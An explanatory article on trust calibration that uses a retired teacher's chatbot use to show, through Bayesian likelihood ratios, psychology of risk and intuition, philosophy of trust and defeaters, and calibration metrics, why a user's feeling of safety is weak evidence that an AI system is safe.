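# Does a user's feeling of safety show that an AI system is safe? Trust calibration and verified reliability

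## What do "feeling safe", "trust", "reliability" and "safety" mean?

Researchers in psychology, philosophy, computer science and engineering study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). Some study how safe people feel with an AI product, how far they trust it and how much they let it decide. Others study how often the products fail and how much damage the failures do. Whether a user's feeling of safety shows that a system is safe depends on how people's feelings and trust relate to these failures, and everyday words make that harder to answer. According to *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, a philosophical study, writers on AI use "safe", "trustworthy" and "responsible" interchangeably, and it is often unclear what they mean.

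Suppose that Ruth, a retired teacher, spends most evenings talking to a chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT that answers typed questions in ordinary language. She asks about recipes, her garden and her husband's medication. In four months nothing has gone wrong that she knows of, and she feels safe. She can see that the answers are quick, polite and well written, and when she checks a fact, she learns whether it was right. But in the answers she doesn't check, errors look exactly like correct information to her. She also can't see how often other people get wrong answers about the same medication, what the chatbot would write to someone in a crisis, or who stores her messages.

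Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in the University of Michigan working paper *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, took the qualities by which people judge whether to trust one another and asked which of them a chatbot user can assess. Users can observe cooperativeness and adaptability. Companies could disclose information about training, reliability, predictability and reputation but, according to the paper, mostly had not. The paper reprints accuracy figures that OpenAI published for GPT-4, so its claim that users have no information about success beyond their own session is too strong. But those figures are averages over whole categories of question, and users don't see them during a chat.

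Carson and colleagues think the conversation still feels safe partly because people carry over habits from dealing with each other. People apply social rules to computers, especially after frequent or prolonged use, and do so more readily with a machine that converses than with a command line. Among strangers, people often extend trust because withholding it would feel like an insult. People also presume that computers are objective, since computers are known for applying rules impartially and humans for being biased. The working paper draws these causes from other people's research and does not test them on chatbot users. It also cites survey evidence that most people are wary of AI, which is slightly at odds with its subtitle, *Why Interacting with GenAI Feels So Safe Yet Remains So Risky*.

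### The basic terms

Ruth's evenings supply an example of each.

- *Feeling of safety*, or perceived safety: a user's sense, while using a system, that it will not harm them or others. Ruth types in her husband's diagnosis without a second thought.
- *Trust*: the attitude that a system will help one reach one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Ruth expects a correct answer about the tablets, and it would matter if she were wrong.
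- *Reliance*: the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting it act, whatever one's attitude. Ruth moves the evening tablet to the morning because the chatbot recommended it.
- *Trustworthiness*: the properties of a system and its provider that would make trust in it well placed. The chatbot is accurate about medicines, and the company behind it repairs the faults it learns of.
- *Reliability*: how often a system does what it should, for stated tasks and conditions. The chatbot answers 97 in every 100 questions about common drug interactions correctly, when people ask them in English.
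- *Verified reliability*: the level of reliability that checkable evidence supports, for stated conditions and with a stated margin of error. An outside laboratory puts such questions to the chatbot, publishes its marking and reports 97 percent, give or take three points.
- *Safety*: an acceptably low risk of serious harm, including rare harms, harms to third parties and harms the user cannot see. The chance that the chatbot's advice will poison Ruth's husband, who never uses it, is acceptably small.

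This definition of trust is one of the most commonly cited in AI research, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a psychology review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026). The review also shows why trust and reliance need separate words. Some people report that they trust an AI system but do not use it. The reverse also happens. In one cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they changed their judgements about equally after advice from either. Researchers may therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same people depending on whether they ask about trust or observe behaviour. Many questionnaires add to the confusion by combining "do you trust it?" and "is it reliable?" into one score.

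Psychologists call trust cognitive when it is based on evidence of the other party's capacities, and affective when it comes from an emotional response. Ruth's trust in the chatbot has some of both. Her recipe conversions keep coming out right, which is evidence that the chatbot can convert recipes. Its replies were also kind one bad night, which made her warm to it but gave her no evidence that it is reliable about drug interactions. When she feels safe, she may not be able to tell which kind of trust she is feeling. Everett and colleagues make the related point that people infer trustworthiness from small cues, so their trust in a system can be higher or lower than it deserves.

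Reliability and safety are also distinct, and a system can have either without the other. In 2025 Carson and colleagues reported that when someone asked ChatGPT for a picture of a clock showing a particular time, it typically drew the hands at ten to two whatever the request, because that is how clocks appear in advertisements. This made it thoroughly unreliable at drawing clocks, but it is hard to see whom that could hurt. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) discuss an example of a reliable but unsafe system that the philosopher J. Adam Carter put to them. The function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching, and it might do so flawlessly and still spread conspiracy theories on a large scale.

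A system can be reliable at a worthwhile task and still be unsafe at it. If a chatbot answers 9,999 of 10,000 medication questions correctly but recommends a lethal dose in the remaining answer, it is 99.99 percent reliable. Reliability measures only how often the chatbot fails, but its safety also depends on how bad each failure is, who is harmed and how many people ask it questions.

### Feeling safe and being safe

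The security specialist Bruce Schneier distinguished the feeling of security from the reality in two essays, both about crime and terrorism rather than AI. The longer one, *The Psychology of Security (Part 1)* (Schneier, 2008), describes the reality in terms of the probability of different risks and the effectiveness of countermeasures. The feeling is a psychological reaction to both. Someone may know that cars kill about 40,000 Americans a year and airliners a few hundred people worldwide, and still be more afraid of flying. Either the feeling or the reality can be present without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

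| | The system is safe | The system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The user feels safe | Ruth relaxes, and the advice about tablets is sound | Ruth relaxes, and now and then the chatbot recommends a dangerous combination |
| The user feels unsafe | Ruth avoids a well-tested chatbot after an alarming news story | Ruth gives up a chatbot whose advice contradicts the leaflet in the box, and is right to |

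Real cases are matters of degree, and a system may be safe for recipes but unsafe for medicines. Ruth knows which row she is in, but she still needs to find out which column.

*The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (Schneier, 2008) holds that feeling secure and being secure match most of the time, and that they converge when people notice what is happening. To notice, people need enough good and bad examples to support a conclusion, and not too much emotion. They can judge a new burglar alarm because crime rates soon show whether it works. They may not be able to judge a new antiterrorism system, because if there were no attacks before or after it, nobody can tell what it did. Chatbots seem to offer both situations. People notice a bad recipe when they eat the meal, but someone who gets a rare wrong answer about medication may never notice the error. A seller can make people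 feel more secure by making them more secure and hoping they notice, or by working only on the feeling and hoping they don't notice that their security is unchanged.

Schneier's longer essay also collects findings from psychologists and risk writers on which risks people exaggerate and which they play down. People exaggerate risks that are new, man-made, much discussed and outside their control. They play down risks that are familiar, taken willingly or bring some benefit. AI can fit both descriptions, since it is new, man-made and much discussed in the news, but the chatbot in Ruth's kitchen is familiar, useful and her own choice. This may explain how people who are wary of "AI" come to feel at ease with the chatbot they use, though this is an inference from general findings about risk.

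In 1997, writing about automation in settings such as aircraft, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation *misuse* and its neglect or underuse *disuse*. Misuse can lead operators to stop monitoring the machine properly. Disuse often follows from false alarms, as when a household takes the battery out of a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast. They used *abuse* for cases where designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result. Misuse and disuse roughly match the two cells of the table in which feeling and reality disagree, but they describe behaviour rather than feelings. Ruth could feel uneasy about the chatbot and still follow its advice because the pharmacy is shut. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and a system's reliability.

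### What users rate when researchers ask about safety

*Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, SOUPS 2025) surveyed 123 people in the United States in December 2024. Participants rated on five-point scales how likely chatbots were to produce various bad outputs, and how trustworthy and fair they found them. The perceived risks fell into three groups. People thought offensive language very unlikely (a median of 1.5) and discrimination unlikely (2.0), and were undecided about unhelpful or false answers (3.0). Average trust was near the middle of the scale. Politeness was rated highest, but it correlated only weakly (0.29) with how reliable people thought chatbots were.

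A statistical analysis sorted respondents by their answers into three groups: 37 "Hesitant Skeptics", who saw high risk and had little trust, 42 "Cautious Trusters" and 44 "Confident Adopters". The Trusters and Adopters rated chatbots almost equally reliable (3.23 and 3.19), but the Trusters thought false or unhelpful answers were more likely (2.76 compared with 2.16). So two people can trust a chatbot equally but see different levels of risk in it. Three quarters of the Adopters used chatbots more than once a week, compared with 41 percent of the Skeptics. A single survey cannot show whether using chatbots builds trust or whether people who already trust chatbots use them more.

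Tolsdorf and colleagues call the study exploratory. The sample was too small to detect modest differences, and one statistical criterion favoured five groups over three. A more important limit for the meaning of "safety" is that the researchers chose the risks themselves and deliberately included only those that a user can observe directly in a chatbot's output. They left malicious use by others and effects on society for other work. A low score on perceived risk therefore reflects a participant's opinion of only the visible part of safety.

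### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers hold that people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair not to collapse, but cannot trust it. The argument goes back to *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier's 1986 article about trust between people, which defines trust as reliance on another's good will. If someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers with nowhere else to go still rely on the shop, perhaps because they expect its new security guards to frighten off the poisoner, but they no longer trust it as they did. Baier also distinguishes being let down from being disappointed. Kant's neighbours, who set their routines by his regular habits, would have been disappointed had he slept in one day, but he would not have let them down. Those who trust, she wrote, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Later philosophers often left out being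 let down and made betrayal the mark of trust, a simplification that *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* corrects.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies the idea to machines using three theories of trust. On the rational theory, to trust someone is to predict what they will do from their past behaviour. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan denies that the theory describes trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct and rely on it, but they have no reason to trust him. The affective theory requires the trusted party to have good will, and AI has no feelings from which good will could come. (Psychologists use "affective trust" to mean an emotion in the person who trusts.) The normative theory requires someone whom others can hold responsible, which for Ryan means the people and organisations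 behind the system. He worries that talk of trustworthy AI lets them avoid that responsibility.

Kelp and Simion disagree. They understand trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and they argue that functions create something close enough to obligations. A heart has the function of pumping blood, so it should pump blood, and an AI system designed to detect tumours should likewise detect them. On this view a patient is entitled to expect the system to work, as one expects a colleague to keep a promise, and not merely to predict that it will. They add that people naturally speak of trusting a well-maintained car and distrusting the neighbour's old wreck, and that anyone who considers this a mistake needs to explain why. They reply that the video recommender may be trustworthy at keeping people watching without being trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories. This is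 consistent, but it also means that a system can be trustworthy on their account without being safe.

Whichever account is right, Ruth needs evidence. If Ryan is right and she can only rely on the chatbot, she needs to know how well it performs. If Kelp and Simion are right, she needs to know whether it is disposed to do what it should. They point out that when the available evidence about a trustworthy party is misleading, it can be that nobody ought to trust it. If her trust belongs with the company, she needs grounds for that trust; Baier asked for good grounds, or at least the absence of bad signs, even between people. Such grounds might come from test results or from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* ties the justification of a belief in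 a system's trustworthiness to the reliability of the process that formed the belief, which in Ruth's case was four months of pleasant evenings.

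## When does a feeling of safety count as evidence?

Ruth's pleasant evenings are evidence that the chatbot is safe only if she would have been less likely to have them with an unsafe one. Bayes' theorem, a formula in probability theory that goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, makes this precise. Its simplest form uses odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 75 percent is odds of 3 to 1. New evidence changes the odds by multiplication:

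odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive medical test, it is the rate of true positives divided by the rate of false positives (*Bayes' Theorem*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses a test that comes back positive for 90 percent of sick patients and 30 percent of healthy ones, a ratio of 3. If one patient in five is sick, a positive result raises the odds of illness from 1:4 to 3:4. This is a probability of about 43 percent, so a patient who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

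We can treat a feeling of safety like a test result. Its likelihood ratio is the probability that a user feels safe if the system is safe, divided by the probability that they feel safe if it is unsafe. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the system is safe, a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is unsafe, and a ratio of 1 means the feeling is not evidence either way. If a company reports that nine in ten of its customers feel safe, readers can interpret that figure only if they have some idea of how many would feel safe if the product were unsafe.

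### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of users feel safe with a safe chatbot and 80 percent feel safe with an unsafe one. A user is then 90/80, or 1.125, times as likely to feel safe if the chatbot is safe. Someone who thought the chatbot equally likely to be safe or unsafe should, after hearing that one user feels safe, raise the odds that it is safe from 1:1 to 1.125:1, or from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

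Now suppose the company gives the chatbot a gentler tone and puts a shield icon beside its name, after which 97 percent of users feel safe if the chatbot is safe and 96 percent feel safe if it is not. The ratio falls to 1.01, and the probability of safety rises only to 50.3 percent. More users feel safe than before, but any one user's feeling is now almost no evidence that the chatbot is safe.

People who agree about the ratio can still reach very different conclusions if they start from different opinions. With the first pair of figures, an optimist who gave the chatbot a 90 percent chance of being safe moves to 91 percent, and a pessimist who gave it 10 percent moves to 11 percent.

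By the same figures, a user who does not feel safe provides stronger evidence than one who does. With the original chatbot, 10 percent of users do not feel safe if it is safe, and 20 percent do not if it is unsafe. The ratio is 0.5, which lowers a starting probability of safety of 50 percent to about 33 percent. One user's unease therefore lowers the estimate by 17 points, while one user's comfort raises it by only three, because most users feel safe in either case.

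A feeling of safety is also limited as evidence. If 80 percent of users feel safe with an unsafe chatbot, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100/80, or 1.25, because at most 100 percent can feel safe with a safe one. A ratio of 1.25 would raise a 50 percent probability that a chatbot is safe to about 56 percent. Unease has no such limit as evidence of danger. If users of a safe chatbot never felt uneasy, one uneasy user would prove the chatbot unsafe.

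This asymmetry depends on the figures. If users feel safe more often with safe systems than with unsafe ones, unease is stronger evidence than comfort whenever the two percentages of users who feel safe add up to more than 100. They add up to less among people who fear most new things. In *Risk as Feelings*, a review of research on emotion and risky choice, Loewenstein, Hsee and colleagues (2001) report that people's sense of risk depends partly on whether a hazard seems new, unknown, unobservable or slow to do harm. An AI product may seem to be all four. If only 30 percent of such people feel safe with a safe chatbot and 20 percent with an unsafe one, their comfort is stronger evidence than their unease.

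| Fictitious case | Feel safe if it is safe | Feel safe if it is unsafe | Chance that it is safe, given a user who feels safe | Chance that it is safe, given a user who does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Chatbot with reassuring design | 97% | 96% | 50.3% | 43% |
| Users who fear new things | 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |

All the chances in the table start from 50 percent. The middle row shows that the reassuring design also weakens unease as evidence, because with these figures the few people it fails to soothe are mostly those who would be nervous anyway. The ratio for comfort can even fall below 1. This could happen if a careful chatbot kept warning people about its own mistakes and a careless one never did, since the careless one might then make more people feel safe.

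Researchers have to estimate the likelihood ratio for a feeling of safety from experiments that give some users a sound system and others a flawed one. They can't simply multiply the ratios for a thousand contented users, because the same soothing design may have reassured all of them.

### What can affect the feeling

A feeling is evidence only about things that can affect it. If the company behind the chatbot leaks Ruth's messages and she never finds out, she feels the same as she would have without the leak. Her feeling then has a likelihood ratio of 1 for "my messages are secure", however strong it is. It also isn't evidence about harm to other people, because it doesn't change when the chatbot gives terrible advice to a stranger in a crisis.

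Rare failures also mostly leave the feeling unchanged. Suppose that the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000 and that Ruth has asked it 400 questions. She has a 96 percent chance of never having had a dangerous answer. Even if she would have recognised one at once and felt unsafe ever after, her comfort would be only weak evidence that such answers don't occur, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.04.

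The claim "the chatbot is safe" is therefore too broad to have a single ratio. Ruth would notice insults immediately. If 95 percent of people feel comfortable with a polite chatbot and 20 percent with an abusive one (again, invented figures), comfort has a ratio of 4.75 as evidence of politeness. People can easily extend this well-founded comfort to the chatbot's answers about drug interactions, where nothing supports it.

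It also matters who is using the feeling as evidence. Ruth feels safe partly because the facts she checked were correct. Her daughter, who doesn't know about those checks, gets some evidence that the system is safe from hearing that her mother feels safe. Ruth already knows the results of her checks, so if she also counts the comfort they gave her, she counts the same evidence twice.

### When intuition deserves trust

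Some people's feelings about danger are very good evidence. Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions often served them well, while Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists found that they disagreed on little, and concluded that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning things a person can detect that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

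Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns met both conditions. They could sense that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Interviewers discussed particular cases with them and identified the signs they were relying on, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Long-range political forecasting does not meet the first condition. Highly educated experts with years of experience did no better than people who read newspapers, probably because the events are too complex for anyone to predict.

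Some environments give misleading feedback, which is worse than uninformative feedback. Kahneman and Klein call these environments "wicked," a term they take from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. They also take from him the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

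Someone in a wicked environment may feel as sure as the nurses did. According to Kahneman and Klein, people cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it is correct, and their confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, even if that information is poor. Kahneman had found this out while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate. So the way to judge an intuition is to examine the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

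Kahneman and Klein wrote about professionals, so applying their conditions to people using AI products is an extrapolation. Both conditions hold fairly well for Ruth's recipes. An experienced cook often notices when a quantity is far too large, and if she misses it, she finds out at dinner. Programmers who run code written by a chatbot are in a similar position, at least for errors that stop the program.

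Medication advice mostly doesn't meet these conditions. A wrong answer can be worded as fluently as a right one, so Ruth has few valid cues. If the advice harms her husband, the harm may appear weeks later and look like old age. She has neither cues nor feedback about the security of her messages. The environment can also change, because a company can replace the model without notice, and what Ruth learned about the old one may no longer hold. If she asks the chatbot whether yesterday's answer was correct and trusts its "yes", her environment becomes a little like the typhoid ward. A pharmacist who asked the chatbot similar questions every day and looked up each answer would be much better placed to judge it, and the pharmacist's unease would deserve more weight than Ruth's.

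People seldom notice where their skill ends. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some parts of a job but not others, and they think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Ruth's well-earned confidence about recipes may likewise extend to topics on which she has had no useful feedback.

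### Liking a product and judging its risk

People who lack a skilled answer to a question may still find that one comes to mind, often because they have answered an easier question without noticing. "How dangerous is this?" is hard, and "Do I like it?" is easy. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, argue that people use their overall good or bad feeling about a thing as a short cut to judging its risks and benefits. ("Affect" here means that feeling of goodness or badness, whether or not the person is aware of it.)

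The idea arose to explain why people tend to see highly beneficial technologies and activities as low in risk. Actual risks and benefits tend to rise together, if they are related at all, because societies rarely tolerate things that are dangerous and useless. Experiments by Finucane and colleagues (2000) suggested that how much people like something explains the pattern. They gave people information about only the risk or only the benefit of something such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefit was high then judged the risk to be lower, although they had learned nothing about risk. The link between low risk and high benefit was also stronger when people had to answer quickly.

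Experts also tended to see more risk in things they liked less. Slovic and colleagues describe a survey in which British toxicologists gave 30 chemical items a quick rating from bad to good, then judged the risk of an exposure less than a hundredth of the level at which a regulator would start to worry. The risks should all have been low, but 95 of 97 toxicologists tended to see more risk in the chemicals they liked less. Financial analysts were a partial exception, and knowing the particular case seems to have helped them. They judged unfamiliar stocks by a general attitude, so "good" stocks seemed both safer and more profitable, but with familiar stocks they expected higher returns to come with higher risk.

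Nobody in these studies rated a chatbot, but the findings apply fairly directly to Ruth. Whatever makes her like the chatbot will probably also make her think it less risky. Familiarity alone may make her like it. Slovic and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200 experiments in which people came to like pictures, sounds and nonsense phrases more simply by encountering them repeatedly. After four months, Ruth might be fond of the chatbot for that reason, whether or not it is safe. This kind of liking raises both the top and bottom figures of the likelihood ratio.

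Sellers deliberately appeal to buyers' feelings. Slovic and colleagues mention a half-page cigarette advertisement that repeated the word "natural" thirteen times, and note that models in clothing catalogues are always smiling. People tend to recognise an argument as an attempt to persuade them, but often do not notice an appeal to their feelings.

In the affect heuristic, feeling shapes judgement. Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that feeling can also conflict with a person's judgement, and that feeling often then determines what the person does. For example, some people fear flying even though they judge it to be safe. Ruth might have the opposite problem. She could agree, if asked, that a chatbot is a risky source of advice about tablets, and still feel no alarm as she types.

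Emotional reactions to risk depend heavily on how vividly people can picture the outcome and much less on how probable it is. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues report, people offered $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid a brief but painful electric shock, people offered $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent. If dread of a shock changes so little over that range, a user's calm is hardly evidence of whether a chatbot gives one dangerous answer in a thousand or one in a million. Vividness also distorts comparisons between dangers. People offered more for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause, including terrorism. Flood insurance, by contrast, is hard to sell even when the government subsidises it heavily. Most people probably find a data leak even harder to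 picture than a flood.

### The case for trusting how things seem

But people without such feelings can do very badly. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a card game with four decks. Two paid $100 a card but had occasional large losses that made them unprofitable overall, and two paid $50 a card and were safer. Most players learned to avoid the $100 decks, and their skin showed signs of arousal just before they reached for one. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, understood the game and wanted to win, but they showed no such arousal, returned to the bad decks sooner and often went bankrupt. Loewenstein and colleagues also note that if the risky decks had paid better in the long run, fear would have cost the healthy players money. The healthy players' fear also came from losses they had seen, and Ruth has had none that she recognised.

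The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a more general view, *phenomenal conservatism*, which holds that if something seems true to a person, the person has at least some justification for believing it, unless there are grounds for doubt. In his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Phenomenal Conservatism*, Huemer includes perceptions, memories and intuitions among the ways things can seem, but excludes wishful thinking. If Ruth believes the chatbot is safe only because she would hate to give it up, the principle does not justify her belief.

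Huemer (2007), in *Compassionate phenomenal conservatism*, argues that rejecting the principle is self-defeating. People who deny that appearances justify beliefs presumably do so because the denial seems true to them, and by their own account that gives them no justification. In 2004, the philosopher Laurence BonJour had suggested that perhaps only some appearances justify beliefs. He had also argued that people need a reason to think their appearances reliable before relying on them. Huemer answers that the same demand would apply to that reason, and to the reason for it, without end. Hanna (2011), in *Against Phenomenal Conservatism*, argues that the principle has unacceptable consequences and must be false.

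Even if Huemer is right, the "some" justification Ruth gets from her feeling may be very slight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a belief may need more justification before a person acts on it when the consequences are serious. A feeling that all is well may be enough for trying a soup but not for combining two drugs. Huemer's principle is also about whether Ruth is reasonable, given how things look to her. She could be reasonable and still feel the same about a dangerous chatbot, in which case her feeling would not help anyone find out whether this one is dangerous.

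### Does knowing about the design cancel the feeling?

Philosophers call grounds for doubt *defeaters*, and John Pollock divided them into two types. Matthew McGrath explains that a rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the grounds for the claim support it. A laboratory's finding that the chatbot recommends lethal doses would rebut Ruth's belief that it is safe. In the usual example of undercutting, someone sees a table that looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. As Kelp explains in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, the table may still be red. But a white table would also look red under that lamp, so the table's appearance no longer justifies the belief that it is red.

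Ruth already has an undercutting defeater for part of what she feels. Critics of phenomenal conservatism imagine a man who looks at a walnut tree and to whom it just seems that someone planted it on 24 April 1914. Huemer answers that any normal person has a defeater for this belief, because people can't date trees by looking at them. Similarly, most adults know that they can't find out how a company stores their messages by chatting with its product.

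Suppose Ruth now reads that a design team gave the chatbot its kindly manner to make users feel safe. This doesn't rebut her belief, since safe products can have reassuring designs too, but it undercuts the belief if the design would have reassured her just as well had the chatbot been unsafe. A warm tone and a shield icon probably would have, and they work like the red lamp. In the invented example, they moved the two figures from 90 and 80 percent to 97 and 96. But the team might instead have reassured users by finding and repairing the faults that worried them. Her comfort would then still depend on the absence of those faults, and the news would hardly weaken her belief.

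So a company's decision to design a product to reassure users is, by itself, a partial undercutting defeater. Until Ruth learns how the designers did it, she should give her feeling of safety less weight, especially for dangers she can't observe. Her confidence in the recipe conversions isn't affected, because it is based on how the meals turned out.

Ruth might object that the design never worked on her and that she feels safe because the answers have been good. According to *Undercutting Defeat*, Scott Sturgeon holds that a fact like this about the design undercuts a belief only in combination with a view about what the belief rests on. If Sturgeon is right, Ruth could accept everything she read about the design and still reasonably trust her feeling, provided that she was entitled to think it came from elsewhere. But Kahneman and Klein found that people are usually unaware of where their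 intuitions come from, so Ruth is a poor judge of whether the design influenced her.

The feeling of safety may also outlast the reasons for it. Psychologists have found that people give less weight to a feeling once they trace it to something irrelevant, but this correction failed in another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe. Volunteers learned Chinese characters with pleasant or unpleasant meanings and came to prefer the characters with pleasant meanings. The researchers then told them that the true meanings were neutral, such as "desk" and "linen". The volunteers learned the new meanings, but their preferences stayed the same.

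## What is trust calibration, and how does it differ from verified reliability?

Ruth still has to decide how far to trust the chatbot, whether or not her feeling of safety is good evidence. Trust calibration is the match between trust and reliability. The idea grew out of research on automation in the 1980s, when computer programs began to advise people on decisions. Users often accepted this advice even when it was clearly wrong, while some operators of control systems ignored information they needed. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces the work on calibration to 1987, when Bonnie Muir proposed a model of trust between people and machines for calibrating users' trust in programs that give advice.

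In 1994 Lee and Moray described calibration as how closely a person's trust in automation matches what the automation can do. That same year, Bauhs and Cooke reported that information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Lee and See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004) drew these ideas together, and many later researchers followed it. Lee and See wanted to explain cases such as the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They also wanted to explain why some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

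One of Lee and See's diagrams plots trust on the vertical axis against the system's capability on the horizontal axis. On the diagonal, trust equals capability. Above the diagonal, people trust the system more than its capability warrants (overtrust), and below it they trust the system too little (undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust). If capability means reliability, someone who trusts a system at 90 percent is on the diagonal when it is right 90 percent of the time.

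A position on the diagonal describes only the level of trust. Lee and See therefore add *resolution*, which is how far trust rises and falls with differences in capability. If a system is excellent at some tasks and poor at others, but a user trusts it almost equally at all of them, the user's trust has low resolution. They also add two kinds of *specificity*. Trust has functional specificity if it attaches to particular functions, as when Ruth trusts the chatbot's recipes more than its medical advice. It has temporal specificity if it follows changes over time, as hers would if she became more careful after the company replaced the model.

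### Perfect calibration with no resolution

Suppose the chatbot answers 99 percent of Ruth's cooking questions correctly but only 81 percent of her questions about medicines, and she asks equal numbers of each. Overall, it is right 90 percent of the time. Ruth gives every answer a 90 percent chance of being right. Her daughter, who has seen test results for each topic, gives the cooking answers a 99 percent chance and the medical answers an 81 percent chance.

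| | Cooking | Medicines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| Ruth's trust | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Her daughter's trust | 99% | 81% | 90% |

On average, both women are perfectly calibrated. But Ruth's trust has no resolution, since it is the same for every answer, and this matters when she has to decide what to check. In 1,000 answers there will be about 100 errors, 5 about cooking and 95 about medicines. If the daughter has time to check 500 answers, she will check the medical ones and find about 95 errors. Ruth has no reason to prefer either topic, so she might check 500 answers at random and find about 50.

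### Measuring the match

The simplest measure of calibration is the average gap:

gap = average stated trust − share of outputs that are right

A positive gap means overtrust and a negative one means undertrust. Both women have an overall gap of zero, but Ruth's is zero only because her errors cancel out. She undertrusts the cooking answers by 9 points and overtrusts the medical ones by 9. Researchers can detect this by calculating the gap for each kind of task and averaging the gaps while ignoring their signs, which gives 9 points for Ruth and zero for her daughter.

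Resolution needs a comparison between right and wrong outputs:

resolution = average trust in right outputs − average trust in wrong outputs

Ruth scores zero. Her daughter's trust averages 90.9 percent for right answers and 81.9 percent for wrong ones, so she scores 9 points. This is still low because, although she knows which topic is riskier, she can't tell which of the medical answers are wrong. Someone who trusted every right answer at 100 percent and every wrong one at zero would score 100 points.

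Researchers who observe what people do, rather than asking for percentages, can use signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Here a "hit" means following right advice and a "false alarm" means following wrong advice:

sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

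The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A sensitivity of zero means a person follows wrong advice as often as right advice. A negative bias means the person leans towards following advice, whether right or wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth follows 90 percent of the chatbot's right advice and 60 percent of its wrong advice. The company then makes the design more reassuring, and these figures rise to 96 and 77 percent. Her sensitivity stays at about 1.0, while her bias moves from −0.77 to −1.24. She is no better at spotting errors and now follows more of them. But if 90 percent of the advice is right, the share of her decisions that are appropriate (following right advice or rejecting wrong advice) rises from 85 to 89 percent. A company that published only this share could claim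 that the new design improves users' judgement.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar pattern. Adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice. In one comparison, however, people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations on following right advice was also not detectably different from their effect on following wrong advice, so the experiment provides no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

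Schemmer and colleagues (2023) devised a pair of measures for experiments in which people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions, which in words are:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user switches to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the user is wrong at first and the AI is right

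relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user keeps a right answer ÷ all cases where the user is right at first and the AI is wrong

Suppose Ruth's first answer is wrong on 20 questions that the chatbot gets right, and she switches to the chatbot's answer on 15 of them. Her RAIR is 75 percent. On 10 other questions she is right and the chatbot is wrong, and she keeps her answer on 4, so her RSR is 40 percent. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100 percent and an RSR of 0, and someone who never does has the reverse. A design change can improve one score and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation.

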